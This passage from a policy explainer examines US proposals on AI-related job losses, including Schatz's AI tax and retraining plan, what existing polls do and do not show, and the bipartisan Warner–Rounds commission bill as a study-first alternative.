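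Retraining attracts less opposition than the tax, but it has critics too. Kumar said in Leddy's article that the federal government has a long history of running large retraining programmes, "none of it very good". Veronica Goodman of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, blames low funding for part of that record. She said in the same article that the United States spends a fifth of the average for advanced economies on such programmes. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) found that many of the recent bills on AI and jobs focus on training, so retraining is the part of Schatz's plan most likely to be included in another lawmaker's bill.

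### What the polls ask

Voters care about AI, but the available polls are a poor guide to whether they would support Schatz's plan. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combines two subjects, and someone worried about electricity bills, someone worried about losing an office job and someone who wanted more data centres could all give the same answer.

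NOTUS cites two Gallup polls. In one, from May, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres near them. In the other, the share who said AI does "more harm than good" rose from 31% last year to 39% this year.

None of these polls measured support for taxing AI companies or for government spending to help people who lose their jobs. A useful question would include the likely cost as well as the benefit, such as "Would you support a tax on large AI companies to pay for job training, even if it made AI services slightly more expensive?" Leaving out the price increase would probably overstate support for the tax.

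### Studying the problem first

The main bipartisan alternative is the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which Warner and Rounds introduced on 11 March 2026, two weeks after Axios reported Schatz's plan. *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (Senator Warner's office, 2026) says the commission would bring together members of Congress from both parties and experts from industry, universities and government agencies. It would have seven months from enactment to publish an interim report on the changes in employment it expects from AI, and 13 months to recommend legislation on training, unemployment insurance, taxation and other subjects.

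Rounds is therefore willing to let a commission study taxes, even though he opposes a tax on AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM also endorsed the bill. A commission costs them nothing and might delay a tax. No labour union is on the published list of endorsers.

The argument for studying the problem first is that Congress does not yet know how large it is. "We still have far more questions than answers," said Josh New of SeedAI, one of the groups backing the bill. Erik Brynjolfsson also endorsed the bill, although the payroll study he led is among the strongest evidence that AI is already hurting young workers. A commission could also work out necessary details, such as how to divide the price of an office suite between the software and its AI assistant, before companies had a draft tax to lobby against.

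The argument for acting first is that help takes time to organise. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who supports Kelly's bill, said that when he was building internet platforms he "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did." If Congress created the commission at the end of March 2027, its interim report would be due in late October. Schatz's trigger, if it were already law, could start a response as early as July 2027. More study also might not settle the argument about causes.

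Waiting for the commission would do little to delay an AI tax. Its final report would be due at the end of April 2028, nine months before Trump leaves office, so Congress could have the recommendations before it had any realistic chance of enacting the tax. Waiting would matter more for extra staff at job centres or a small trial of subsidised jobs. Congress could fund those through its annual spending bills while the commission worked, and the results would give the commission better evidence than forecasts.
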